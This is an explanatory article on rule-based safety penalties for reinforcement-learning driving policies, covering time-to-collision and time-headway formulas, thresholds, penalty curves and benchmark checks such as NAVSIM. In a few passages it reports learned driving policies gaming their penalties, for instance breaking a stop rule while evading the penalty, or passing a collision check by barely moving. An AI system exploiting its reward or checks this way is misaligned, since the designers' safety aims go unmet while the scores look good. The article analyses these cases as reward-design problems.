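# Rule-based safety penalties for driving policies: time-to-collision, time headway, blind-spot and stop-sign checks

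## What a safety indicator is and how it reaches the policy

A rule-based safety penalty is an amount that a training program subtracts from a driving policy's reward when an indicator, a short hand-written function, detects that the car is breaking a safety rule. The policy is the learned function that maps what the car observes to what it does. The indicator reads the scene around the car and returns whether, or how far, the car is violating the rule. Typical indicators estimate how many seconds remain before a collision, measure how closely the car follows the vehicle ahead, look for a vehicle in the next lane before a lane change, or check that the car stopped where it had to. Apart from crashes, these penalties are often the only training signal about what safe driving is.

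### Reinforcement learning for driving

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical score. At each short, fixed time step, the policy receives a state and returns an action. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in driving, the state often contains the vehicle's position, velocity and heading, and the action often consists of an acceleration and a steering angle. The simulator then advances the scene one step and returns the next state and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting position until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

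The policy's goal is a high total over the episode, called the return. Most methods discount it: a reward that arrives *k* steps from now counts for less than the same reward today. From step *t* onwards, the discounted return is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so anything that the designer leaves out of the reward has no influence on the result, unless the designer supplies it through some second signal.

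### Why a penalty for collisions alone teaches slowly

The simplest way to put safety into the reward is a fixed negative number at a collision and zero at every other step. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites a dozen works that do this. The penalty varies widely. It is −100 in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), −50 in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) and −1 in *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios* (2025). Its effect depends on the other reward terms. In the last paper the weight on speed is 0.2, so before rescaling a crash cancels the speed reward from about five steps at top speed.

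A collision penalty comes late, whatever its size. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes driving as a task with delayed feedback, which makes it hard to work out which earlier behaviour led to the outcome. If a simulator runs ten steps a second and the decisive mistake came three seconds before impact, a penalty of −50 is discounted to about −37 at the moment of the mistake with γ at 0.99, and to about −2 with γ at 0.9. The thirty actions in between, including any hard braking in the last second, also precede the crash, so the learning algorithm needs many crashes to distinguish the mistake from the braking.

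Crashes also become rarer as training goes on. An untrained policy crashes constantly, but later in training perhaps one episode in a thousand ends in a collision. If each episode lasts 300 steps, only one step in 300,000 then carries any information about safety. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulator that removes a vehicle once it has crashed, so the collision penalty can apply at only one step, whereas the penalty for leaving the road gives the policy continuous guidance.

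A collision-only reward treats a car that misses a pedestrian by centimetres the same as one that passes at a comfortable distance. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) argue that the main problem with such a reward is that it ignores the risk in the actions that lead up to a crash. They added a risk term that grows as clearances shrink and report 21% fewer collisions on average than with baseline rewards, at simulated intersections without traffic lights. They also restructured the rest of the reward, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to the risk term alone.

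A policy can still learn from sparse safety signals, but it learns slowly and needs a lot of simulated driving. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) reward little besides progress along the route, end the episode at a collision, and scale the reward down for milder violations such as speeding. They compared this simple reward with a popular one that gives the policy much denser feedback. They measured a driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. With 256 samples per update, the policy scored 21 under the simple reward and 34 under the dense one. With 1,024 samples per update, the score under the dense reward fell to 2, while the score under the simple reward rose to 38. A later version, trained on 300 million samples, reached 64.

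### Surrogate safety measures

Traffic engineers faced the same shortage of crashes long before anyone trained a driving policy. An engineer who judges a junction by its accident record has to wait for accidents, and *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) notes that crashes are rare and random and that crash reports contain little information about how the people involved behaved. Engineers therefore use surrogate safety measures, which are quantities computed from ordinary traffic that stand in for crashes. Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2017) write in *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on highways* that a good surrogate occurs more often than a crash, can be observed in traffic, and reflects how crashes come about.

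Safety indicators grew out of near-miss studies. Engineers began to count traffic conflicts systematically in the late 1960s, but they needed an objective way to decide what counted as one. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, described a near miss as producing "more than an ordinary amount of danger". He measured that danger by the time two vehicles need to collide "if they continue at their present speeds and on the same path" (both quoted in Antonsson (2022), *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*). This is time-to-collision (TTC), which remains the most frequently used surrogate safety measure. Later measures include post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a conflict point and another arriving there.

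Researchers disagree about how well such quantities predict crashes. Traffic analysts usually measure the severity of an encounter by its lowest TTC. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, object that a lowest value above zero already shows that no crash happened. Near misses selected this way belong to a different chain of events from crashes, and Johnsson and Laureshyn consider the theoretical case for predicting one from the other "quite shaky". They prefer the TTC when a road user starts to evade, before the outcome is settled.

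This objection applies only in part to a training penalty, because the indicator runs at every step and nobody selects the worst moment afterwards. The penalty still assumes constant motion, although road users routinely change speed and direction for bends, turns and traffic lights. *HERMES* (2026) notes that TTC can therefore raise a false alarm when evasive action is already under way, and can miss a hazard that the present trajectories do not yet reveal. During training, such a false alarm penalizes the policy even though the car is already braking as it should.

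### One time step, from scene to policy update

An example with invented numbers shows how an indicator reaches the policy. The ego vehicle, the car that the policy drives, travels at 20 metres per second. The lead vehicle, the nearest vehicle ahead on the ego vehicle's path, travels at 15 metres per second, and the gap between them is 10 metres.

**Scene data.** The indicator needs positions, speeds and often a map, and it usually takes them from the simulator's own records rather than from the car's cameras. It may therefore "know" about a vehicle that the policy cannot observe. The data come from a handful of sources:

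- NGSIM is a collection of vehicle trajectories that a US Federal Highway Administration programme extracted from video of American highways and city streets in the mid-2000s.
- nuPlan is a collection of recorded real-world driving with a simulator that replays the recordings around a planner under test.
- NAVSIM draws on a reprocessed version of nuPlan, as *BrainWAM* (2026) explains, and scores a planned path over four seconds while the other traffic follows its recorded motion.
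- CARLA, which Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, survey across about 100 papers, is an open-source 3D simulator of city and highway driving.
- highway-env is an open-source set of small, simplified driving tasks, such as highways, roundabouts and intersections, that run quickly on an ordinary computer.

NAVSIM's fixed traffic matters for training as well as testing, because some teams use the NAVSIM score as a reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) names two planners trained this way, ReCogDrive and NoRD. TTC is one component of that score. Other cars in the simulation do not brake or make room for the ego vehicle, so TTC is calculated for encounters in which only the ego vehicle can react.

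**Choice of road user or map element.** Most surrogate measures describe one pair of vehicles in one kind of arrangement, so the code has to pick the pair. In the example it picks the lead vehicle. *CARGO* (2026) considers the nearest neighbours in front and behind, while *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) adds up the risk over every interacting pair within a set radius. A must-stop check has to find a stop line or a sign instead. An error in this choice carries through to every later step, even if the formula is correct.

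Time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 10-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives a TTC of 2 seconds. If the lead vehicle is faster than the ego vehicle, the closing speed is negative and TTC is undefined, as Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues point out. The code must still return something, and programmers normally choose a value that means "no danger". If the code also returns that value when data are missing, it fails silently, reporting no danger without having run the check.

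**Threshold.** The designer has decided that anything under 3 seconds is too close. Two seconds is less than three, and the indicator fires.

**Penalty.** The car earned 0.5 for progress during this step. The training program subtracts a penalty of 1, and the reward becomes −0.5.

**Policy update.** Many algorithms train a second function, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the value *V* of a state, meaning the discounted return that the policy can expect from there. Delavari and colleagues give a simple form of the comparison that drives learning:

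$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage *A* is positive when a step went better than the critic predicted and negative when it went worse. A car that earns 0.5 at every step, with γ at 0.99, has a value of 50. An ordinary step then gives 0.5 + 49.5 − 50 = 0, which doesn't change the policy. The penalised step gives −0.5 + 49.5 − 50 = −1, so the update makes the action just taken a little less likely in similar states. If the car keeps following too closely, the critic learns to predict the penalty, and a step that opens the gap then scores better than predicted and becomes more likely. Each update changes the policy very little, but the effect builds over many thousands of steps, which is why an indicator that fires often can change the policy faster than a rare crash.

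### Yes/no or graded, penalty or cost

The indicator in the example is a yes/no indicator. It fires below 3 seconds and is silent above. A TTC of 2.9 seconds and a TTC of 0.3 seconds cost the same, so a policy at 0.3 seconds gains nothing by easing off to 1 second; it has to cross the threshold before the reward changes. A graded indicator returns how bad the situation is. Abouelazm and colleagues' 2024 review describes a penalty that applies below a threshold and grows with the inverse of TTC. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* uses an exponential curve for each pair of vehicles:

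$$r_{\text{safety}} = -\alpha_s \sum \exp(-\mathrm{TTC}/\beta)$$

Here α_s sets the size of the penalty and β sets how quickly it fades as TTC increases. A pair incurs 37% of the maximum penalty when its TTC equals β and 5% when its TTC is three times β. Even a small increase in TTC now reduces the penalty. But the penalty never quite reaches zero, so the policy also receives a small one in ordinary traffic.

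Some rules, such as stopping at a red light, can only be obeyed or broken, so *Balancing Progress and Safety* subtracts a fixed 1 for a broken traffic rule, while its risk term varies smoothly with distance. The 2024 review recommends combining a one-off penalty for collisions with a continuous term for risk. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) does this by penalising low TTC during the episode, then subtracting 50 and ending the episode if the car crashes.

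The designer also chooses whether the indicator's output becomes a penalty or a cost. A penalty is part of the reward, along with speed, comfort and progress, so a policy can accept a violation if it gains enough elsewhere. A cost is kept separate from the reward. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) rewards speed and reaching the right lane, and records a cost when time headway falls below a threshold. Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs, at its present speed, to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. *CARGO* builds its cost from collisions and TTC and requires each vehicle's expected discounted total to stay under a limit, an approach called constrained training. Instead of setting a weight for each violation, as with a penalty, the designer then sets how much violation to tolerate overall, and the training method finds the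 weight. Both approaches depend on the same indicator, so a limit on the cost restricts only what the indicator measures.

### What the code detects and what the designer meant

The penalty depends on what the code detects, which may differ from what the designer meant. In the worked example, the learning algorithm received only the number −0.5, with no information about the designer's concern over rear-end crashes. Any behaviour that doesn't trigger the indicator avoids the penalty, whether or not it is safe.

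Knox and colleagues treat this as a general hazard of reward shaping, their term for rewards that steer behaviour instead of measuring the outcomes people care about. They judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used reward shaping, including one that rewarded larger distances from other vehicles. Penalties for short TTC or short headway fit the description, since a two-second gap hurts nobody in itself. They advise measuring outcomes and leaving the method to the policy. That advice is sound where outcomes are plentiful, but the outcome here is a crash, and designers use indicators because crashes are rare.

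*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a reward that used fixed distance thresholds to make the car stop where traffic rules required it. The car stopped too early with the original thresholds, and with smaller ones it learned to break the rule while avoiding the penalty entirely. The designers then replaced the thresholds with a virtual lead vehicle in the car's path, so that the car would stop as it would behind real traffic.

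## Time-to-collision: formula, thresholds and penalty curves

In full, the time-to-collision (TTC) of one car following another in the same lane is

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}}} \ \text{ if } v_{\text{ego}} > v_{\text{lead}}, \qquad \mathrm{TTC} = \infty \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here *d* is the distance from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the lead vehicle's rear bumper. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 metres per second, the lead vehicle drives at 15, and the gap is 30 metres. The closing speed is 5 metres per second, so TTC is 6 seconds. If neither vehicle changes speed, TTC falls by one second every second, so two seconds later the gap is 20 metres and TTC is 4 seconds. If the ego vehicle instead slowed to 17 metres per second with the gap still at 30 metres, TTC would be 15 seconds.

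TTC responds strongly to small changes in speed, which suits a policy that controls the accelerator and the brake. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, TTC is infinite however short the gap, so designers use time headway to cover that case.

The sign of the closing speed matters, but not every published formula keeps it. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) divides distance by the absolute difference between the two speeds. By that formula, a lead vehicle 10 metres ahead and pulling away at 5 metres per second has a TTC of 2 seconds, although the gap is growing. The error may not have affected the study's results, because its TTC values came from the built-in calculation in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator.

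*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar error in its influential reward for car following. It defines relative speed as the lead vehicle's speed minus the follower's, then divides the gap by it, which makes TTC negative whenever the gap is closing. The penalty ignores negative values, so anyone who copied the printed equations would penalise the car only when the lead vehicle pulled away. The paper's own code presumably has the sign right, because the trained model had fewer low TTC values than human drivers.

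### TTC in two dimensions

The car-following formula works only when both vehicles move along the same line. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, each travelling at 10 metres per second and 20 metres from the point where their paths cross. Their speeds are equal, so the formula gives an infinite TTC, but the cars will collide in less than two seconds.

The general definition drops the requirement of a shared lane. Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)*, an entry in an online catalogue of safety measures, gives a definition that amounts to

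$$\mathrm{TTC} = \min\{\tau \ge 0 : D(\tau) = 0\}$$

where *D*(τ) is the predicted distance between the two road users τ seconds from now. TTC is the first future moment at which that distance reaches zero, or infinity if it never does.

A common way to compute this is to move two rectangles forward in time. Synopsys, a software company, documents a calculator that reads the position, velocity and size of the ego vehicle and of every other moving object. If the ego vehicle already overlaps another object, the calculator returns zero. Otherwise it looks for the first collision that would happen if both kept their present velocities. If each car in the crossing example is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the outlines first touch after about 1.7 seconds, before the centres would meet at 2 seconds.

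When the calculator finds no collision, it returns a large fixed value instead of infinity. In Synopsys' *predictive_ttc_calculator.h*, that value is 20,000 milliseconds, or 20 seconds. Such a cap is harmless as long as it is well above the penalty threshold.

A quicker method, used in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), skips the step-by-step projection and divides the distance between two vehicles by the rate at which it is shrinking. In the crossing example, the centres are 28.3 metres apart and approach at 14.1 metres per second, which gives 2 seconds. But a shrinking distance doesn't always end in a collision. If the second car starts 30 metres from the crossing point instead of 20, the ego vehicle clears the crossing about 0.4 seconds before the other car enters it. The outlines never touch, so the true TTC is infinite, but the centre-to-centre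 formula gives 2.6 seconds. The paper refines the estimate by measuring distances along many rays from the ego vehicle to the outlines of other vehicles. It uses the lowest TTC of a simulated run to search for dangerous test cases, where an occasional false alarm does less harm than it would in a reward.

### NAVSIM's one-second check

NAVSIM, the benchmark that scores a planned path against recorded traffic, evaluates TTC along the whole plan. It simulates the ego vehicle following the plan for four seconds in 0.1-second steps. At each step, it projects the ego vehicle forward at constant velocity and heading and checks for a collision. The TTC sub-score starts at 1 and drops to 0 if TTC falls below the threshold at any step.

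*NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, says only that TTC must not fall below "a certain threshold". *iPad* (2025), which describes a planner that learns from NAVSIM's scores, gives the threshold as 1 second, as does *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025). Kashyap Chitta worked on both *NAVSIM* and *Centaur*, so 1 second is very likely the benchmark's own setting.

This is a lenient check. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at a constant 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a lead vehicle at a constant 15. When the plan ends after four seconds, the gap is 10 metres and TTC is 2 seconds, so the plan gets the full sub-score even though it leads to a crash two seconds later. With an initial gap of 24 metres, TTC would fall to 0.8 seconds by the end of the plan and the sub-score would be 0. A plan whose TTC stayed below 1 second throughout would also get 0.

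Trained planners rarely fail the time-to-collision check. Each scene scores either 0 or 1, so the average sub-score is the share of scenes that pass. In a comparison in *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), that share ranges from 91.6% to 96.0%, so planners fail the check in roughly 4 to 8% of scenes.

Those few scenes matter for teams that use the NAVSIM score as a training reward. *WAM-Diff* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) samples a group of candidate plans for each scene, scores each one in NAVSIM, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the candidates pass the TTC check, or all fail it, the sub-score adds the same amount to each and cancels out when the group average is subtracted. The policy therefore learns about TTC only from scenes in which some candidates pass and others fail.

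Li and colleagues found a different problem with the yes/no result. Their planner learns which plans go with which rewards, then generates plans for a high target reward. They found that high-reward plans tend to sit right at the edge of the safety rules, where the planner does not clearly separate passing plans from failing ones. With the original training signals, raising the target reward made overall performance worse. They replaced the single TTC result with a list of projected collision times, one for each future step, but made other changes at the same time, so the improvement cannot be credited to the TTC change alone.

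A driver can also pass the TTC check by hardly moving. As a baseline, Sima and colleagues replaced a planner's uncertain plans with the closest of 20 preset trajectories. With one measure of uncertainty, the TTC sub-score rose from 93.9 to 99.1 while the progress sub-score fell from 86.5 to 13.2. They made these replacements at run time and didn't train a policy on them, but a TTC penalty in training also favors hardly moving unless the reward for progress is strong enough.

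### Where thresholds come from

Traffic engineers have not agreed on a single time-to-collision threshold. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) cites values from 1.5 to 4 seconds and adopts 1.5 seconds, the value in the US Federal Highway Administration's software for counting traffic conflicts. Zhu and colleagues found values from 1.5 to 5 seconds. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* uses 4 seconds.

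Some researchers set a lower TTC threshold for automated cars because these cars react faster than people. *A Co-Simulation Study to Assess the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which simulates a hurricane evacuation, counts a conflict below 1.5 seconds for human drivers and below 0.5 seconds for automated vehicles. A faster reaction shortens the delay before braking, but the car still needs distance to slow down. If the gap closes at 5 metres per second, a TTC of 0.5 seconds leaves 2.5 metres, and the car must immediately brake at 5 metres per second squared to avoid contact. The lower threshold also makes automated vehicles look safer in any comparison of conflict counts, even if they drive exactly as people do.

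Zhu and colleagues set their threshold at the 10th percentile of the TTC values in 1,341 car-following events, each longer than 15 seconds, from NGSIM recordings of the I-80 motorway near San Francisco. This gave 7 seconds, well above the range in the literature. The method is easy to repeat, but it measures what is unusual on one road rather than what is dangerous, because a tenth of the values will fall below the 10th percentile whether the traffic is cautious or reckless. The recordings cover 45 minutes of one afternoon in 2005, as congestion built up and reached its peak, and a free-flowing motorway could give a quite different threshold.

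The table shows the effect of changing the threshold. The second and third columns assume a gap that closes at a steady 5 metres per second and a simulator that runs ten steps a second. The last column gives the steady braking needed to avoid contact when the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second. This braking rate equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC.

| Threshold | Gap at which the indicator fires | Penalised steps before impact | Braking needed from 20 m/s |
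|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.5 m | 5 | 20 m/s² |
| 1 s | 5 m | 10 | 10 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 7.5 m | 15 | 6.7 m/s² |
| 4 s | 20 m | 40 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 7 s | 35 m | 70 | 1.4 m/s² |

A low threshold delays the penalty. At 20 metres per second, a 1-second threshold triggers it when avoiding the stationary vehicle takes about all the braking a car can manage on a dry road. The policy can still learn to act earlier, because the critic learns to predict the penalty, but some of the delay that slows learning from collision penalties remains. The last column also shows that the braking required at a given threshold depends on the closing speed. A TTC of 1.5 seconds requires hard braking at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, but only gentle braking, 1.7 metres per second squared, at 5 metres per second.

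A high threshold penalises ordinary driving. A 5-second threshold would penalise 35% of the events with human drivers in Zhu and colleagues' recordings of commuter traffic, because TTC dropped below 5 seconds at some point in each of them. A 7-second threshold would penalise more.

Even a low threshold can fire during a normal, gentle stop. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 14 metres per second, brakes at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared, and stops 2 metres behind the last vehicle. Its TTC is 3.6 seconds when it starts to brake and falls to a minimum of about 1.4 seconds shortly before it stops. A 1-second threshold never fires, but a 1.5-second threshold fires for one second, while the car slows from 4 to 2 metres per second. A 7-second threshold fires from 98 metres away, long before the car needs to brake, and continues almost until it stops.

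### Four penalty curves compared

Once TTC drops below the threshold, a penalty curve sets how much to subtract from the reward. The next table compares four curves with a 7-second threshold. The first three have a maximum of 1. The last comes from Zhu and colleagues, who add log(TTC/7) to the reward. Its sign is reversed here so that a larger number means a larger penalty.

| Curve | Penalty at 6 s | at 2 s | at 0.5 s | Upper limit |
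|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear: 1 − TTC/7 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Squared: (1 − TTC/7)² | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Logarithmic: −log(TTC/7) | 0.15 | 1.25 | 2.64 | none |

The yes/no curve is flat except for a jump at the threshold, so it gives the policy no slope to follow. The linear curve rises at a constant rate as TTC falls below the threshold. The squared curve is nearly flat just below the threshold and steepens as TTC falls, so it penalizes mild violations only lightly. That is useful with a threshold as high as 7 seconds, because much normal driving falls below it.

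The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as TTC approaches zero. In Zhu and colleagues' reward, the term for keeping a good following distance is worth at most about 0.65 per step, and all the weights are 1, so the TTC penalty outweighs that term once TTC drops below about 3.7 seconds. This strongly discourages near-crashes, but a single step with a tiny TTC can produce a penalty large enough to destabilise training. The logarithm is undefined at a TTC of zero, so the code needs a minimum value.

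How much braking reduces the penalty depends on more than the slope of the curve, because the policy controls the brake and not TTC directly. Suppose the gap is closing at 5 metres per second, and for one step of 0.1 seconds the policy either coasts or brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the limit in Zhu and colleagues' model. The table shows how much smaller the next penalty is if the car brakes.

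| Curve | Saved by braking at 6 s | Saved by braking at 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.054 | 0.018 |
| Squared | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Logarithmic | 0.062 | 0.063 |

Under the linear curve, one step of braking reduces the penalty less when TTC is lower. The step cuts the closing speed by 6%, which raises TTC by about 6%, or about 0.12 seconds at a TTC of 2 seconds and 0.36 seconds at a TTC of 6 seconds. The logarithmic curve is steeper at low TTC, which offsets the smaller gain in seconds, so the immediate benefit of braking is about the same at any TTC below the threshold. The squared curve gives its greatest immediate benefit at 3.5 seconds, halfway to the threshold. Over more steps, braking also avoids larger penalties later, and the critic passes that benefit back to earlier actions.

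### A squared curve at an intersection

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, use the squared curve with a much lower threshold. They trained a policy in CARLA to cross an intersection while a cyclist runs a red light, one car follows a metre behind and another drives alongside. For each of these road users *i*, they estimate a probability of collision as

$$P_i = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TTC}_i}{1.5}\right)^2 \ \text{ if } 0 \le \mathrm{TTC}_i \le 1.5, \qquad P_i = 0 \ \text{ if } \mathrm{TTC}_i > 1.5$$

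*P* is 0 at a time-to-collision of 6 or 2 seconds, 0.25 at 0.75 seconds, and 1 at contact. The penalty subtracted from the reward is five times the sum of *P* × *H* over road users, where *H* is the harm that a collision would do. *P* × *H* also serves as a separate cost for each road user.

Harm here means the sudden change in the ego vehicle's own speed:

$$H_i = \frac{m_i}{m_{\text{ego}} + m_i}\,\lvert \mathbf{v}_{\text{ego}} - \mathbf{v}_i \rvert$$

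where *m* is mass and **v** is velocity. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car of equal mass at 10 metres per second with a TTC of 0.75 seconds. *H* is 5, and the penalty is 5 × 0.25 × 5 = 6.25 per step. The reward for holding the target speed is at most 3 per step, and a collision costs 100, so sixteen such steps cost as much as a crash.

This definition of harm gives a smaller penalty for a potential collision with a cyclist than with a car, although the cyclist is far more likely to die. If the ego vehicle weighs 1,500 kilograms and a cyclist with a bicycle weighs 90, a collision at the same relative speed changes the ego vehicle's speed by only 0.57 metres per second, so the penalty at the same TTC is about a ninth of the penalty for a car. Lian and colleagues compensate in the separate costs, where they give cyclists the highest built-in priority, but they do not correct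 the penalty in the reward.

### The choice of vehicle can decide the result

The code has to pick a road user before it can calculate a TTC, and *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which that choice reverses the result. The paper's software checks whether a car keeps a TTC of more than 2 seconds to any vehicle ahead.

In the example, the ego vehicle drives at 5 metres per second along an 80-metre lane that splits into a left and a right lane at its end. The ego vehicle's centre is 73.5 metres along the lane. A vehicle in the left lane travels at 5 metres per second, and a vehicle in the right lane travels at 2 metres per second. Both have their centres 2 metres past the split. All three vehicles are 3 metres long.

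The distance between centres is 6.5 + 2 = 8.5 metres in both cases. Subtracting half a length for each vehicle leaves a gap of 5.5 metres. If the ego vehicle goes left, the closing speed is zero and TTC is infinite. If it goes right, the gap closes at 3 metres per second and TTC is 1.8 seconds, which breaks the rule. Whether the scene counts as a violation therefore depends on the assumption about the lane.

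Two plausible shortcuts would miss the violation. One is to look for a lead vehicle only in the ego vehicle's current lane, which finds none because both vehicles are beyond the split. The other is to measure the distance from centre to centre, which gives 8.5 / 3 = 2.8 seconds and passes the check.

Labzhaniia and colleagues' software avoids the first problem by following each lane the ego vehicle could take and giving a separate result for each. The check takes 23 to 61 microseconds with up to 50 surrounding vehicles, which is fast enough to run in training. But a training program needs one number per step, and a policy that outputs only steering and acceleration doesn't directly indicate which lane it will take. The code can use the lane on the planned route, which is wrong whenever the policy leaves the route. It can also use the lowest TTC over all possible lanes, but then a car about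 to turn safely into the left lane is penalized for the slow vehicle on the right.

Lian and colleagues add up the risk from every nearby road user, which removes the need to choose, but the terms can then conflict. In their scenario, braking for the cyclist increases TTC to the cyclist and reduces it to the car behind. When they trained a standard constrained method on separate costs for different road users, the updates for some pairs of costs often pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. NAVSIM avoids the conflict with following traffic by not counting rear-end collisions against the ego vehicle, so that traffic has little influence on the score.

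### What constant velocity leaves out

The assumption of constant motion gets worse the further ahead the check looks, especially in two dimensions. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car travelling at 10 metres per second is about 1 metre from its straight-line projection after one second, which is less than a lane width, and about 16 metres from it after four seconds. At that point the projected car is far outside its lane, possibly among oncoming traffic, and the indicator may fire on a vehicle the real car was never going to meet. A 7-second threshold can make sense on a straight motorway, as in Zhu and colleagues' data, but not for projected outlines on a winding street.

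Other versions of TTC replace the assumption. Criticality Metrics' *PTTC (Potential Time To Collision)* describes one in which the lead vehicle brakes at a constant rate *b* while the ego vehicle keeps its speed. With closing speed Δ*v* and gap *d*, the time to collision is

$$t = \frac{-\Delta v + \sqrt{\Delta v^2 + 2bd}}{b}$$

as long as the lead vehicle is still moving at impact. In the opening example, with a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, braking by the lead vehicle at 3 metres per second squared cuts the time from 6 seconds to 3.1. Two cars 10 metres apart at equal speed now have a value of 2.6 seconds instead of infinity. The catalogue warns that the formula is less valid than general TTC, since it covers only car following with a braking leader.

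Labzhaniia and colleagues assume constant acceleration, so their calculation accounts for braking already under way. This removes the false alarm in the standard example of a car stopping behind a queue, provided the car keeps braking. They state that their results hold only under the assumed forecast, because the software does not explore other actions surrounding drivers might take.

Criticality Metrics' *Worst Time To Collision (WTTC)* defines worst-case TTC as the time to the earliest collision over every path that the two road users could take. The catalogue recommends it for selecting and filtering recorded data. As a training penalty, it would trigger in almost any dense traffic, because a car in the next lane can always swerve into the vehicle's path.

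### From single moments to whole trips

TTC describes one moment, but a dangerous approach lasts for a while. Minderhoud and Bovy proposed two measures in 2001 that take duration into account. Time exposed time-to-collision (TET) is the total time that a vehicle spends below the threshold. Time integrated time-to-collision (TIT) also counts how far below the threshold it goes. For a single vehicle and a threshold TTC*,

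$$\mathrm{TIT} = \int \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{TTC}^* - \mathrm{TTC}(t)\right) dt$$

If a yes/no penalty subtracts 1 at each time step when TTC is below the threshold, and the simulator runs ten steps a second, the total penalty over a trip is ten times TET in seconds, before discounting. A linear penalty also adds up to a multiple of TIT. The designer's choice of penalty curve therefore determines how a long, mild violation is weighed against a short, severe one.

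Suppose the TTC threshold is 4 seconds. On one trip, TTC stays at 3.5 seconds for four seconds. On a second trip, it drops to 1 second for one second. TET is 4 seconds for the first trip and 1 second for the second, so a yes/no penalty totals 40 on the first and 10 on the second. Training on that penalty would favor the second trip, although it comes much closer to a crash. The linear curve penalizes the second trip more, with totals of 5 for the first and 7.5 for the second. The squared curve widens the gap, with totals of 0.6 and 5.6.

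## Time headway: the check for following too closely

Time headway (THW) covers the case that time-to-collision (TTC) misses: two cars close together at the same speed. Reinforcement-learning code usually calculates it as

$$\mathrm{THW} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}}}$$

where *d* is the bumper-to-bumper gap, as in the TTC formula. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres has a headway of 1.5 seconds. The lead vehicle's speed does not appear in the formula.

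### Two quantities with one name

Traffic engineers usually define the term slightly differently. *Comparison of Car-Following Behavior in Terms of Safety Indicators* (Liu and Selpi, 2020) defines time headway as the time between the front bumpers of two successive vehicles passing the same point. A sensor in the road can measure this directly, but a sensor on a car measures the distance to the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. Liu and Selpi call the time calculated from that distance the time gap. Other researchers also call this time headway. For example, *Preferred or Adopted Time Headway?*, a driving-simulator study, measures headway from the rear of the lead vehicle.

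At a steady speed, the two quantities differ by the time the ego vehicle takes to cover the lead vehicle's length *L*:

$$\text{front-to-front headway} = \frac{d + L}{v_{\text{ego}}} = \mathrm{THW} + \frac{L}{v_{\text{ego}}}$$

The table shows how much bumper-to-bumper headway remains when a car keeps exactly 2 seconds front to front.

| Ego speed | Behind a 4.5 m car | Behind a 16 m truck |
|---|---|---|
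| 5 m/s | 1.10 s | impossible (the truck's length alone takes 3.2 s) |
| 10 m/s | 1.55 s | 0.40 s |
| 20 m/s | 1.78 s | 1.20 s |
| 30 m/s | 1.85 s | 1.47 s |

Applying a 2-second threshold from road-sensor data to the bumper-to-bumper gap therefore makes the rule stricter, especially in slow traffic behind long vehicles. Doing the reverse makes it more lenient.

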